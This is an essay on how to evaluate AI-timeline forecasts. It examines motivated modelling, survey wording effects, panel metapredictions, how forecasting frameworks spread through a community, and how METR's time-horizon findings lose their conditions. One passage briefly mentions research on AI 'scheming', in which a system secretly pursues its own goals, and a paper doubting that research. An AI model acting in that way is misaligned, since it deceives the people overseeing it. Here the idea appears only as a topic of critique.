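The superforecasters' case points to a weakness in the whole procedure. It identifies the most important step in the forecaster's written argument, but she may have reached her number some other way. She may have felt strongly that AGI would arrive around 2030 and then, in good faith, built a model whose inputs produced that date. The analyst would conclude that her forecast depends on, say, algorithmic progress. But if the estimate of algorithmic progress changed, she would leave her forecast where it was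 or adjust another input to preserve it.

Even the forecaster may not be able to tell whether a model shaped their view or their view shaped the model. Cotra recalled in the *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the outputs of her 2020 model had been close to her overall view at the time. She added that this view bounced around a lot, and that on another day, or with another framing, she would have given meaningfully different numbers. Very likely the model influenced her view, and her view also guided the many judgement calls in the model, such as how to weight the anchors and how far to slow the algorithmic trend.

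When the evidence only loosely constrains the inputs, a forecaster can more easily steer towards a preferred date by accident. In the uplift calculation, varying a single input across the values people defend gives anything from 13 to 44 months, so a forecaster with a date in mind could reach it without choosing a number that looked odd. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and the time horizon gave him basically the same answer, "independently", and this made him somewhat more confident. The three methods use different data, but the same person guessed the parameters for all of them, and the same model turned each into a date. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the group may have been "subconsciously biased" towards its existing views. The forecasters tried not to look at results while they chose their inputs, except that Lifland had seen the output of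 the simple uplift model before he set his. The group is more candid about this than most forecasters, but the possible bias is a reason to treat the agreement between methods as fairly weak evidence.

An analyst can check whether a forecast comes from the model presented with it by looking for a dated record of the inputs from before anyone ran the model. The analyst can also ask the forecaster what her median would be if a particular input turned out differently, and compare her answer with the model's output. If the model's median moves by two years and hers wouldn't move at all, her forecast doesn't come from the model. When the forecaster isn't available for questions, past revisions can serve the same purpose. Greenblatt's forecast moved four times as far as the trend did, and he could say what else had changed.

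Forecasts are much easier to assess when forecasters keep their intuition separate from their model's output. The old *AI 2027* model gave Lifland a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He distrusted that result because models of this kind tend to contain unnoticed mistakes, so he published 2030 instead. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Since both dates are on record, readers can see that more than a year of his forecast came from judgement, and can assess the model and his judgement separately.

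## Checking what the question itself assumes

A forecaster who sets out her own argument also picks her own target. In a survey, the people who write the question pick it for her, and their wording can move her answer by decades. A reader can find most of what a question assumes by checking five things:

- the target, or what has to happen;
- the threshold, or how much of it has to happen and how well;
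- the resolver, the person or rule that decides whether it has happened;
- the conditions that respondents must take for granted;
- the form of the answer, such as a year or a probability.

AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, something about the questions caused the difference.

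### Tasks and occupations

In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labour. HLMI covers every task and full automation covers every occupation, but both require machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, the researchers told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

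Both questions use the same threshold, and their targets are very close. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the median forecast was 2116 for full automation and 2047 for HLMI, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

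The gap appeared again in the 2024 survey, whose results AI Impacts published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives medians of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation. This 56-year gap is the smallest so far, and the survey team still doesn't know what explains the gap.

In a preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several possible causes of the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for full automation. One is that only the HLMI questions told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or a ban on research could therefore consistently give an early date for HLMI and a late one for full automation.

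But this would require researchers to be very pessimistic. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while full automation did not reach even 20% until 2051. If the two are the same event and a disruption would prevent it, researchers would have to think a disruption by mid-century is at least 60% likely. Some may, but it's hard to believe that the average researcher does.

The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, most often in computer and mathematical work (91 answers). Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs. Respondents may also have thought of occupations as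 involving more physical work than tasks do, or unintentionally forecast adoption despite the instruction. AI Impacts could test the effect of order by asking some respondents about full automation without the preliminary questions.

Careful drafting evidently doesn't remove the problem. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it tested the questions by having people take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant. It still keeps several versions in the survey because earlier rounds showed that the answers depend on which version people see.

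Neither question specifies who would decide whether the milestone had been reached. For the survey's shorter milestones, such as folding laundry, "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Applying a test like that to HLMI would require someone to judge what labs could do in every kind of work, including work no lab had tried to automate. A benchmark can't settle that, and two fair-minded judges could give dates years apart.

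### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half are given fixed years and estimate the chance that the milestone will have arrived by each one. The two forms produce different forecasts, even though they should describe the same belief. In 2023, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years when AI Impacts asked for years, and within 34 years when it asked for probabilities.

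The effect is visible in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out. These are the median responses:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

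Researchers asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving typically gave one 20 years away, but those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years typically said 30%. Grace and Stewart's preprint gives the two forms of the question equal weight because nobody knows which produces more accurate answers. The published date of 2047, which was 24 years away at the time of the survey, falls between the two groups' answers and doesn't represent either well.

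The choice between tasks and occupations matters more than the form of the question. The combined forecast put full automation 93 years away, nearly four times as far as HLMI, while asking for probabilities only doubled the forecast time. Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it, which gives a rough check on both dates. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the HLMI date than to the one for full automation. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because the pace could change and reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them.

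### Turning the answers into a headline

Each respondent gives three points, each a year paired with a probability. AI Impacts combines thousands of these responses into a single forecast by fitting a smooth curve to each person's points and averaging the curves' probabilities for every year. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey to see how much each step affects the forecast.

The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced AI Impacts' fitted curves with curves that match all three points exactly. AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, which has two parameters and so can't generally pass through three points. The fit can therefore be poor for individual respondents. One gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

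How the answers are averaged matters more. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few people type enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this, but the analyst still has to choose between the mean and the median. If three researchers give a milestone a 2%, 5% and 80% chance by 2060, the mean is 29% and the median is 5%. In the survey data, the median starts out below the mean and rises above it later, so its curve is steeper and the forecast looks more certain. The choice barely changes the year at which the curve crosses 50%, but it moves the early and late dates a lot.

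| Combined forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(These figures come from Adamczewski, whose reconstruction of the full-automation curve crosses 50% in 2110, slightly before the published 2116.)

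The 80% date for full automation is in the 29th century partly because respondents were split. For 2080 and 2100, one large group put the chance near zero and another put it near one. A mean of around 50% therefore mostly reflects the relative sizes of the two groups rather than a typical opinion, and quoting 2116 as what researchers expect misrepresents the views of most of them.

Adamczewski's own headline date of 2073 pools the answers about tasks and occupations, weighted equally. He argues that most readers will remember only one number and, given two, will choose the one they like. He looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or full automation, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. AI Impacts had also led with HLMI in its own summary, *2022 AI expert survey results*, and admitted to "biasedly not including" the answers about full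 automation.

Pooling removes that choice, but 2073 isn't a forecast of either event as the respondents understood it. If they read the two questions differently, the average has no clear meaning. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines the year and probability forms, which also disagree, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle should report four results. He is only moderately confident that pooling the two questions is an improvement, and much less confident about using the median. It is probably better to report both dates with their definitions, and to use 2073 only when there is room for just one number.

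### Forecasts about what a panel will say

Some questions ask for a metaprediction, a forecast of what a group of people will say rather than what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute has used them in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. One question described scenarios for AI progress and asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose each one.

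The institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. The blogger titotal, who had criticised the curve in the *AI 2027* model, objected that a share of panelists is not a probability, and the institute corrected its description.

The difference can be large. Let p be the chance a panelist gives to a rapid scenario. She expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and a share b to choose it if it doesn't. Her answer should then be

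expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a forecaster thinks the rapid scenario has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of panelists to choose it if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't, because they are enthusiasts or read the description loosely. She should therefore expect 21.5% of the panel to choose it, more than twice her probability. If she gave the scenario a 90% chance instead, her expected share would be 73.5%. With those two rates, her expected share always lies between 15% and 80%, even if she is certain about the outcome. It would match her probability, whatever that probability is, only if she expected every panelist to judge correctly.

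Readers also can't tell from the share alone how likely respondents think the scenario is. An average answer of 25% could come from people who think it has a 25% chance and trust the panel completely, or from people who think it has a 15% chance and expect the mistakes described above.

In 2026 LEAP instead asked about AGI with a question that depends on whether a majority of panelists agree that AGI exists. A majority rule avoids much of the earlier difficulty. If 80% of the panel would recognise AGI and only 15% would announce it prematurely, a majority will agree if and only if AGI has arrived, so the chance of a majority equals the chance of AGI. Forecasters only have to judge whether each group would be more than half the panel, not estimate its size.

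AGI is unlikely to arrive on a day that everyone can recognise. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The respondents all had the same definition and could look at the same AI systems, but they still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.

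Under a majority rule, AGI did not exist for this group in October 2026. If everyone who expected it within two years came to believe that it had arrived on time, the share who believed AGI existed would reach 46.6%, still short of a majority. The question would resolve during the following three years, once enough of the people who expected AGI in that period agreed that it had arrived. The poll is small and LEAP's panel is different, but the same thing could happen there. Two panelists might expect identical technology but give dates several years apart because one expects her colleagues to take longer to agree that it is AGI. A panelist's answer to this question is therefore partly a forecast of how quickly experts will change their minds.

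### Misjudging other experts

A panelist needs an accurate picture of her peers to answer a metaprediction well. If the panelist who gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance thought that 25% of the panel, instead of 15%, would choose it wrongly, her answer would rise from 21.5% to 30.5% even though her view of AI had not changed.

Some evidence suggests that experts misjudge each other's views. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. 44% answered "not much", 46% chose a moderate amount and 10% said "a lot". Among respondents who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the median was 20, but about 15% answered seven or less and another 15% answered 50 or more. If seven or 50 years counts as a lot of disagreement with 20, more people were far from the typical view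 than thought they were. The comparison is loose because the survey didn't define "a lot".

In a 2025 survey on subjective experience in AI systems by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, researchers gave their own estimates and also guessed their colleagues' median. Their guesses seem to have been well above the actual median. If so, an analyst who treated the guesses as the researchers' own beliefs would overestimate how convinced the field was. Caviola and Bradford Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey about computers that might have experiences of their own, also includes peer forecasts.

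Such questions are still worth asking. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that decisions about AI already depend on guesses about the future, and that when no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones. It also warns against treating the resulting numbers as highly reliable.

A similar argument supports having a panel of experts resolve a question. Nobody has an instrument that detects subjective experience, and any fixed test for AGI might turn out to measure something else once a system passes it. A benchmark score would give a clearer result, but on a narrower question that people may no longer care about by the time it resolves. A panel can consider evidence that the question's writers could not have foreseen. If the institute also asks panelists for their own probability that the event will happen, readers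 can see how much of the forecast is about AI and how much is about the panel. The best way to resolve a question about whether AGI exists in 2060 may be to ask informed people in 2060.

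## Tracing how a framework spreads

When two forecasters use the same definition or give nearly the same date, one may have got it from the other, both may have got it from somebody else, or each may have worked it out alone. To find out which, a researcher can look for the earliest use of a term or number, map citations and co-authorship, trace funding, or ask forecasters which people's judgment they trust. Each method misses a lot, so it helps to use more than one.

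### Dates, citations and grants

Changes in forecasts are easiest to date when forecasters have kept records. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland reconstructed his own past median dates for AGI and those of Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-author on *AI 2027*.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Gap in years |
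|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 |

Lifland did nearly all of the moving before they published *AI 2027* in April 2025. He attributed his change in mid-2024, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. The next change, to 2032, came partly from benchmark scores that were higher than he would have guessed. Influence also ran the other way. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing had convinced him. (How much of such a change to credit to company and how much to evidence is a separate problem.)

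Even this record is incomplete. Lifland wrote that he had forgotten why he made two of his changes. Publication dates can also mislead. The group began drafting what became *AI 2027* in January 2024, and early versions of its timelines model helped move Lifland's median that December, four months before the model was published. The meaning of a term may also change. Kokotajlo's earliest figure is a 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, given in answer to a 2018 question. Lifland converted this into a median of roughly 2070 for AGI, which the group now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

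A shared mistake is often better evidence of copying than a shared fact, because two people can easily find the same correct number separately but will seldom make the same error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how fixing a modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A forecaster whose later chart still shows the higher values probably took them from an old version. The old values do little harm to her forecast, because a 20% error moves it by less than six weeks if horizons double every four months.

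Citation networks are less useful for tracing influence in AI forecasting than in most sciences, because much of the work appears in blog posts. Acknowledgements can be more useful than references. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland, METR's Ajeya Cotra and Megan Kinniment, and four others. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt was one of six authors of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Scott Alexander, who mostly defers to that project in his own forecast, wrote or co-wrote several posts for its blog, as he explained in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures blogging and AMA*. One was about whether METR's time horizons might be doubling faster than every seven months. Counting Redwood, METR, the AI Futures Project and Astral Codex Ten as four separate sources would overlook these connections.

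But people who comment on each other's drafts don't necessarily agree. A commenter on titotal's critique of *AI 2027* pointed out that Gary Marcus had received the scenario's full draft, including the background research. A network diagram would place him close to the authors, though he is among the best-known sceptics of rapid progress. Such diagrams also leave out conversations. In August 2025, around the time of a conversation with Greenblatt, Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029. Outsiders know about the conversation only because he mentioned it online.

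Funding records show who had the money to keep working. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups "navigating transformative AI". Cotra wrote her 2020 timelines report while working at Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also supported the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) and is Transformer's main funder.

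Yet Transformer published both that critical article about AI safety and Nathan Witkin's attack on METR's graph, so funding evidently doesn't determine what a recipient says. Funders may choose people who already agree with them, in which case a grant helps a framework spread without changing the recipient's mind. Grant records also leave out salaries, shares in AI companies and friendships.

### Asking forecasters whom they trust

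Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who quoted a timeline had formed an independent impression, meaning the forecast they would give if they set aside what others believe. People might be treating one another's dates as separate evidence when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". This could make them overconfident, and groups of friends could settle on similar dates for no good reason.

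In October 2022 Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Ninety-one people answered. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents' own views, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed, well ahead of everyone else. Giving first choices three points, second choices two and third choices one produced broadly similar results.

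Counting names overstates the variety, because some of these people relied on similar assumptions or arguments. The analysis therefore grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's biological-anchors model into one cluster around Open Philanthropy, and put Yudkowsky in another with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. Three of the five people named most often belong to the Open Philanthropy cluster, so a respondent who listed all three might have thought she was consulting more widely than she was.

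Anyone could take part, so the respondents probably don't represent forum users, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on AI timelines. The survey also didn't ask how much weight people gave to each source, so readers can't tell respondents who copied Cotra's date exactly from those who moved their own dates slightly towards it.

Respondents also had an incentive to claim a view of their own, because people on these forums admire independent thinking. Anonymity wouldn't entirely remove this pressure, since it can be uncomfortable to admit even to oneself that one has no view. One respondent later admitted that they had perhaps been too eager to claim an "inside view", and that what they had was a mixture of confusion, intuition and beliefs picked up from other people.

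People may not know when they are deferring. A commenter on Clarke's post imagined someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away and is given technical reasons why. She may think the reasons persuaded her when she changed her mind mostly because she trusts the speaker. Clarke reasonably doesn't count it as deference when someone adopts an argument because she finds it convincing, but a respondent can't apply that definition if she can't tell whether she was persuaded by the argument or by her trust in the speaker.

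Another commenter described "anti-deference", which means rejecting a view because of who holds it. If Marcus says deep learning cannot produce AGI, and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, people might respond by expecting AGI even sooner. Marcus would then have influenced their forecasts without appearing in the survey.

A third commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had said AI was about to pass some threshold. They were repeating what smart people they trusted had told them. The commenter talked to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Much of the apparent agreement may have come from Hassabis alone, though he was well informed, and the prediction came true about a year later.

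The newer evidence is mostly forecasters' remarks about themselves. Kokotajlo said in August 2026 that he had partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on coding uplift, which is more precise than anything in the survey because he identified the number he changed. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research sooner than the group itself did. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies thought they could automate their coding by 2029, that would be good evidence against it happening, so the fact that some do must be slight evidence for it. These remarks show that prominent forecasters still defer to each other, but not how common deference is or whether Cotra would still rank first.

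### Forums, careers, papers and prizes

Clarke surveyed the community as an insider. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied it as a research subject in a 2024 paper for *First Monday*, asking which social, intellectual and organisational practices develop and maintain it. They qualitatively analysed activity at its four core sites: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

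The paper opens with an imaginary student who wants to work on the ethics of technology. She joins a campus group that reads books like *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. She gets her reading, her friends and her idea of a useful career from the same network, so she could absorb its framework for forecasting AI without setting out to study forecasts.

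Several of these channels often appear together. In 2026 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed Kokotajlo about *AI 2040: Plan A* for its podcast. When Rodriguez and Cox (2026) posted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, they also invited readers to apply for jobs on the podcast team. On AXRP, Lifland advised newcomers to AI forecasting to start by criticising someone else's work or writing their own version of *AI 2027*, and pointed them to his reading list. The advice is practical, and he plainly wants criticism, since he also asked readers to pick the parameter in his group's model that they think is most wrong and explain why. But someone who starts this way will usually begin with the model's parameters rather than ask whether to use that kind of model at all.

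Training programmes bring in many more people. Applications to one of the best known, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer says it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism funds much of this training. METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. The people who select trainees and staff therefore have some influence over which ideas the next forecasters know best.

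A prize can spread a framework even to people who dislike it, because entrants have to answer the sponsor's question in terms the judges will accept. Ahmed and her colleagues also describe how grants from the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, expanded the community in 2022. The fund closed when his exchange collapsed that year, but they found the community "still going strong" afterwards, which suggests it didn't depend on one donor.

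Their study explains how a framework could spread but doesn't measure how many people adopted a particular timeline or how far the framework moved them. It also doesn't show that AI safety researchers are more closed than other groups. Ahmed and her colleagues chose to examine one community closely and mostly set aside its rivals, including the "AI ethics" researchers who concentrate on present harms.

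Transformer argues that the community is unusually closed. In the San Francisco Bay Area, funders, safety researchers and company staff are often friends, housemates or partners. Researchers must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, and working on alignment for a living isn't enough. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual machine-learning venues, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

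People in a group like this may mistake agreement for truth. Transformer cites a paper that compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. The paper notes that most claims about scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who have argued that AGI could be near. They might therefore read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Forecasting carries the same risk because people often have to judge by eye whether a trend is bending.

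Researchers in the field mainly reply that they need to move quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers have handed the job to ChatGPT. The independent researcher Alex Altair says it is much easier to work with someone he already knows than to vet a stranger.

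These are good reasons to post a paper online before a journal accepts it, but weaker reasons to rely on the same small group to read it, because outsiders can also respond quickly. titotal's critique came about two months after *AI 2027*, and another reader, Peter Johnson, had found problems even earlier. Lifland's group made corrections, though he still thought titotal undervalued this kind of work. The group had also sent its draft to Marcus. On this evidence, the AI Futures Project is more open to outside criticism than Transformer's description of the field suggests. Lifland was disappointed that so few people had built anything substantial on the scenario or written exciting alternatives to it.

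### Company leaders and sceptical academics

The same tests apply to groups that forecasters rarely scrutinize in this way. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The essays are Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (23 September 2024) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Scholars of technology call such essays vanguard visions, meaning authoritative accounts of a technology's future by those closest to building it.

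Barkett found the same four moves in Altman's and Amodei's essays, even though Altman's is about 1,000 words long and sounds like prophecy, while Amodei's is ten times longer and full of qualifications. Each writer denies being a prophet while predicting the future, and presents AGI as the next step in human history. Each acknowledges risks but fits them into an optimistic story, and each implies that his company is indispensable without describing it as a business.

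Barkett argues that competitors have good reasons to sound different, so the similarity probably comes at least partly from the position the two companies share. Amodei's essay appeared within weeks of Altman's, so he could have borrowed from it, and the publication dates can't show whether he did. Barkett accepts that imitation, coordination and market pressure may all have contributed. The comparison also doesn't show whether readers believed either essay.

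Money is a more important clue with this group. A leader's forecast can attract investment and staff, which may help bring about what it predicts. The public also sees a filtered version of what people inside the companies think. A former OpenAI researcher told the publication Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would become than for claims about its downsides.

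Outside forecasters don't simply adopt the companies' dates, although the AI Futures Project gives some weight to company researchers' views. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research turned this into a checkable claim and gave it about a 6% chance, though it gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

Academics sceptical of AGI have their own network. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and MIRI's warning that AI could wipe out humanity. They asked the same questions of each text, including who wins and loses, and whether people can still change the outcome.

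MIRI writes about misalignment and survival and Andreessen about growth, while DAIR writes about oppression, communities and the right to refuse a harmful technology. DAIR doesn't treat AI as a single inevitable destination. Someone who shares that view may think "when will AGI arrive?" is a bad question, so this framework spreads mostly by changing what people ask, and looking for similar forecast dates would miss it. Oldenburg and Papyshev also see a kind of fatalism among critical scholars, some of whom describe AI's harms as so deeply embedded that regulation can seem pointless. But they took only one text from each group, and a manifesto is weak evidence of how much the group's members disagree.

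Citations also show how ideas spread among these scholars. Barkett, at Columbia University, and Oldenburg and Papyshev, in Copenhagen and Hong Kong, all analyse AI as a "sociotechnical imaginary", a society's shared picture of a desirable future that technology will bring. Both papers take the term from Sheila Jasanoff's work and quote the same sentence to define it, so their agreement that powerful groups present AI as inevitable isn't entirely independent. Sharing a source doesn't make them wrong, just as using METR's data doesn't make a forecaster wrong.

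### How a finding loses its conditions

A finding can lose its qualifications before journalists see it. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would beat a superforecaster score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The institute's blog called superforecasters "the most bullish group".

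Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) compared this with the full report. Many forecasters had explained that the test favours AI. The human score has been fixed since 2024, many questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and so many AI systems take the test that one may eventually pass by luck. Superforecasters could therefore expect an early win for AI without thinking it would mean much. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this reading. The blog had also said that people debated the milestone's significance, but left out their reasons.

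METR's time horizon comes with more conditions, including the software tasks and the 50% success rate, and people have dropped most of them at one time or another. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, explains that the horizon measures the human labour an AI can replace, not how long the AI can work independently. AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do, so Claude Mythos Preview's sixteen-hour horizon doesn't mean it runs unattended for sixteen hours.

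People sharing the result dropped its limitation to software tasks very early. After METR published the study in March 2025, Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts had applied the result to tasks in general, though the study made no such claim. None of the posts he had seen mentioned that other kinds of work might follow a different trend. The limitation matters because companies can train a model heavily on software problems, whose answers are easy to check, and may not get the same gains elsewhere.

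METR extrapolated the trend it had measured to the point where AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month. According to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, many people read the study as a broader prediction that within five years AI could do anything a person can do remotely in a month, which would be enough to automate much of the economy.

People often left out the uncertainty too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the frontier models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. People were drawing conclusions about AGI timelines and US-China competition from differences between models in that range.

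A researcher can trace these losses by listing the original conditions and checking which appear in each retelling. In the METR cases, nearly every omission makes the result sound more impressive, which would be surprising if people dropped conditions at random. Simple claims may be easier to repeat, and people who expect rapid progress have less reason to look for conditions. Some retellings do keep them. Newsroom America, for example, reported in its headline about METR's later results that gains were continuing "on verifiable tasks".

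METR's choice of graph also affected what people repeated. Witkin notes that METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make them more like real work, and that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He argues that METR should have led with that result and that the benchmark would then have had much less impact. He is probably right about the impact, but METR did publish the messiness results, and the trend is informative too, so leading with the trend isn't evidence that METR hid anything.

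METR's staff have tried to restore the missing context. Kwa wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support, although he still believes in the core results. His colleague Sydney Von Arx told a journalist that people were "reading too much into the graph", and Thompson quoted her when he examined common misreadings of the chart. Thompson thinks a more careful reading suggests that AI will be more chaotic than sceptics expect but will affect the economy less than most enthusiasts predict.

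### *AI 2027* in the press and in Washington

Journalists decide which experts the public hears from. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets in 2018. About a third of the people and organisations cited came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities. Nearly 60% of the articles were about a company's product, announcement or initiative. The proportions may have changed since ChatGPT was released, but the reason for them, that companies keep producing news, probably hasn't.

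*AI 2027* attracted attention even though its team had no product to sell. In their launch post, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen introduced Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher whose earlier predictions had held up well, and linked to a *New York Times* article about him. They also said that Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Within a few weeks, by the team's count, nearly a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. On AXRP, Lifland said the response was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations.

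The scenario also reached senior officials. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), a preview of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. Two weeks earlier, Cotra, whom Clarke's respondents had often named, was due to brief senators privately with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026).

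None of this shows that an official adopted the group's dates. Vance could have read the scenario and rejected it. For better evidence, a researcher could look for its terms, milestones or dates in official reports and draft laws, and check that they weren't already there before April 2025. Reports can also repeat forecasts made elsewhere, so a policymaker may, for example, remember a date as RAND's when RAND was only summarising a survey. Public consultations are useful because responses are usually named and dated. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act, which found that different groups framed their concerns about AI in distinct ways. Comparing such responses with the final text can show whose terms lawmakers kept, but not what persuaded them.

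The title helped the scenario spread, but it also focused attention on a single year. Lifland thinks many readers correctly learned from it that AGI could come soon. But some focused on 2027 itself, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast.

The problem grew when the group released a new model at the end of 2025. In late January 2026, the AI Futures Project listed errors in articles by *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and *The Washington Post*. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Four of the outlets compared the year the authors had once thought most likely with a different statistic from the new model. This comparison exaggerates the change, because a forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely single year and still think AGI will probably arrive later.

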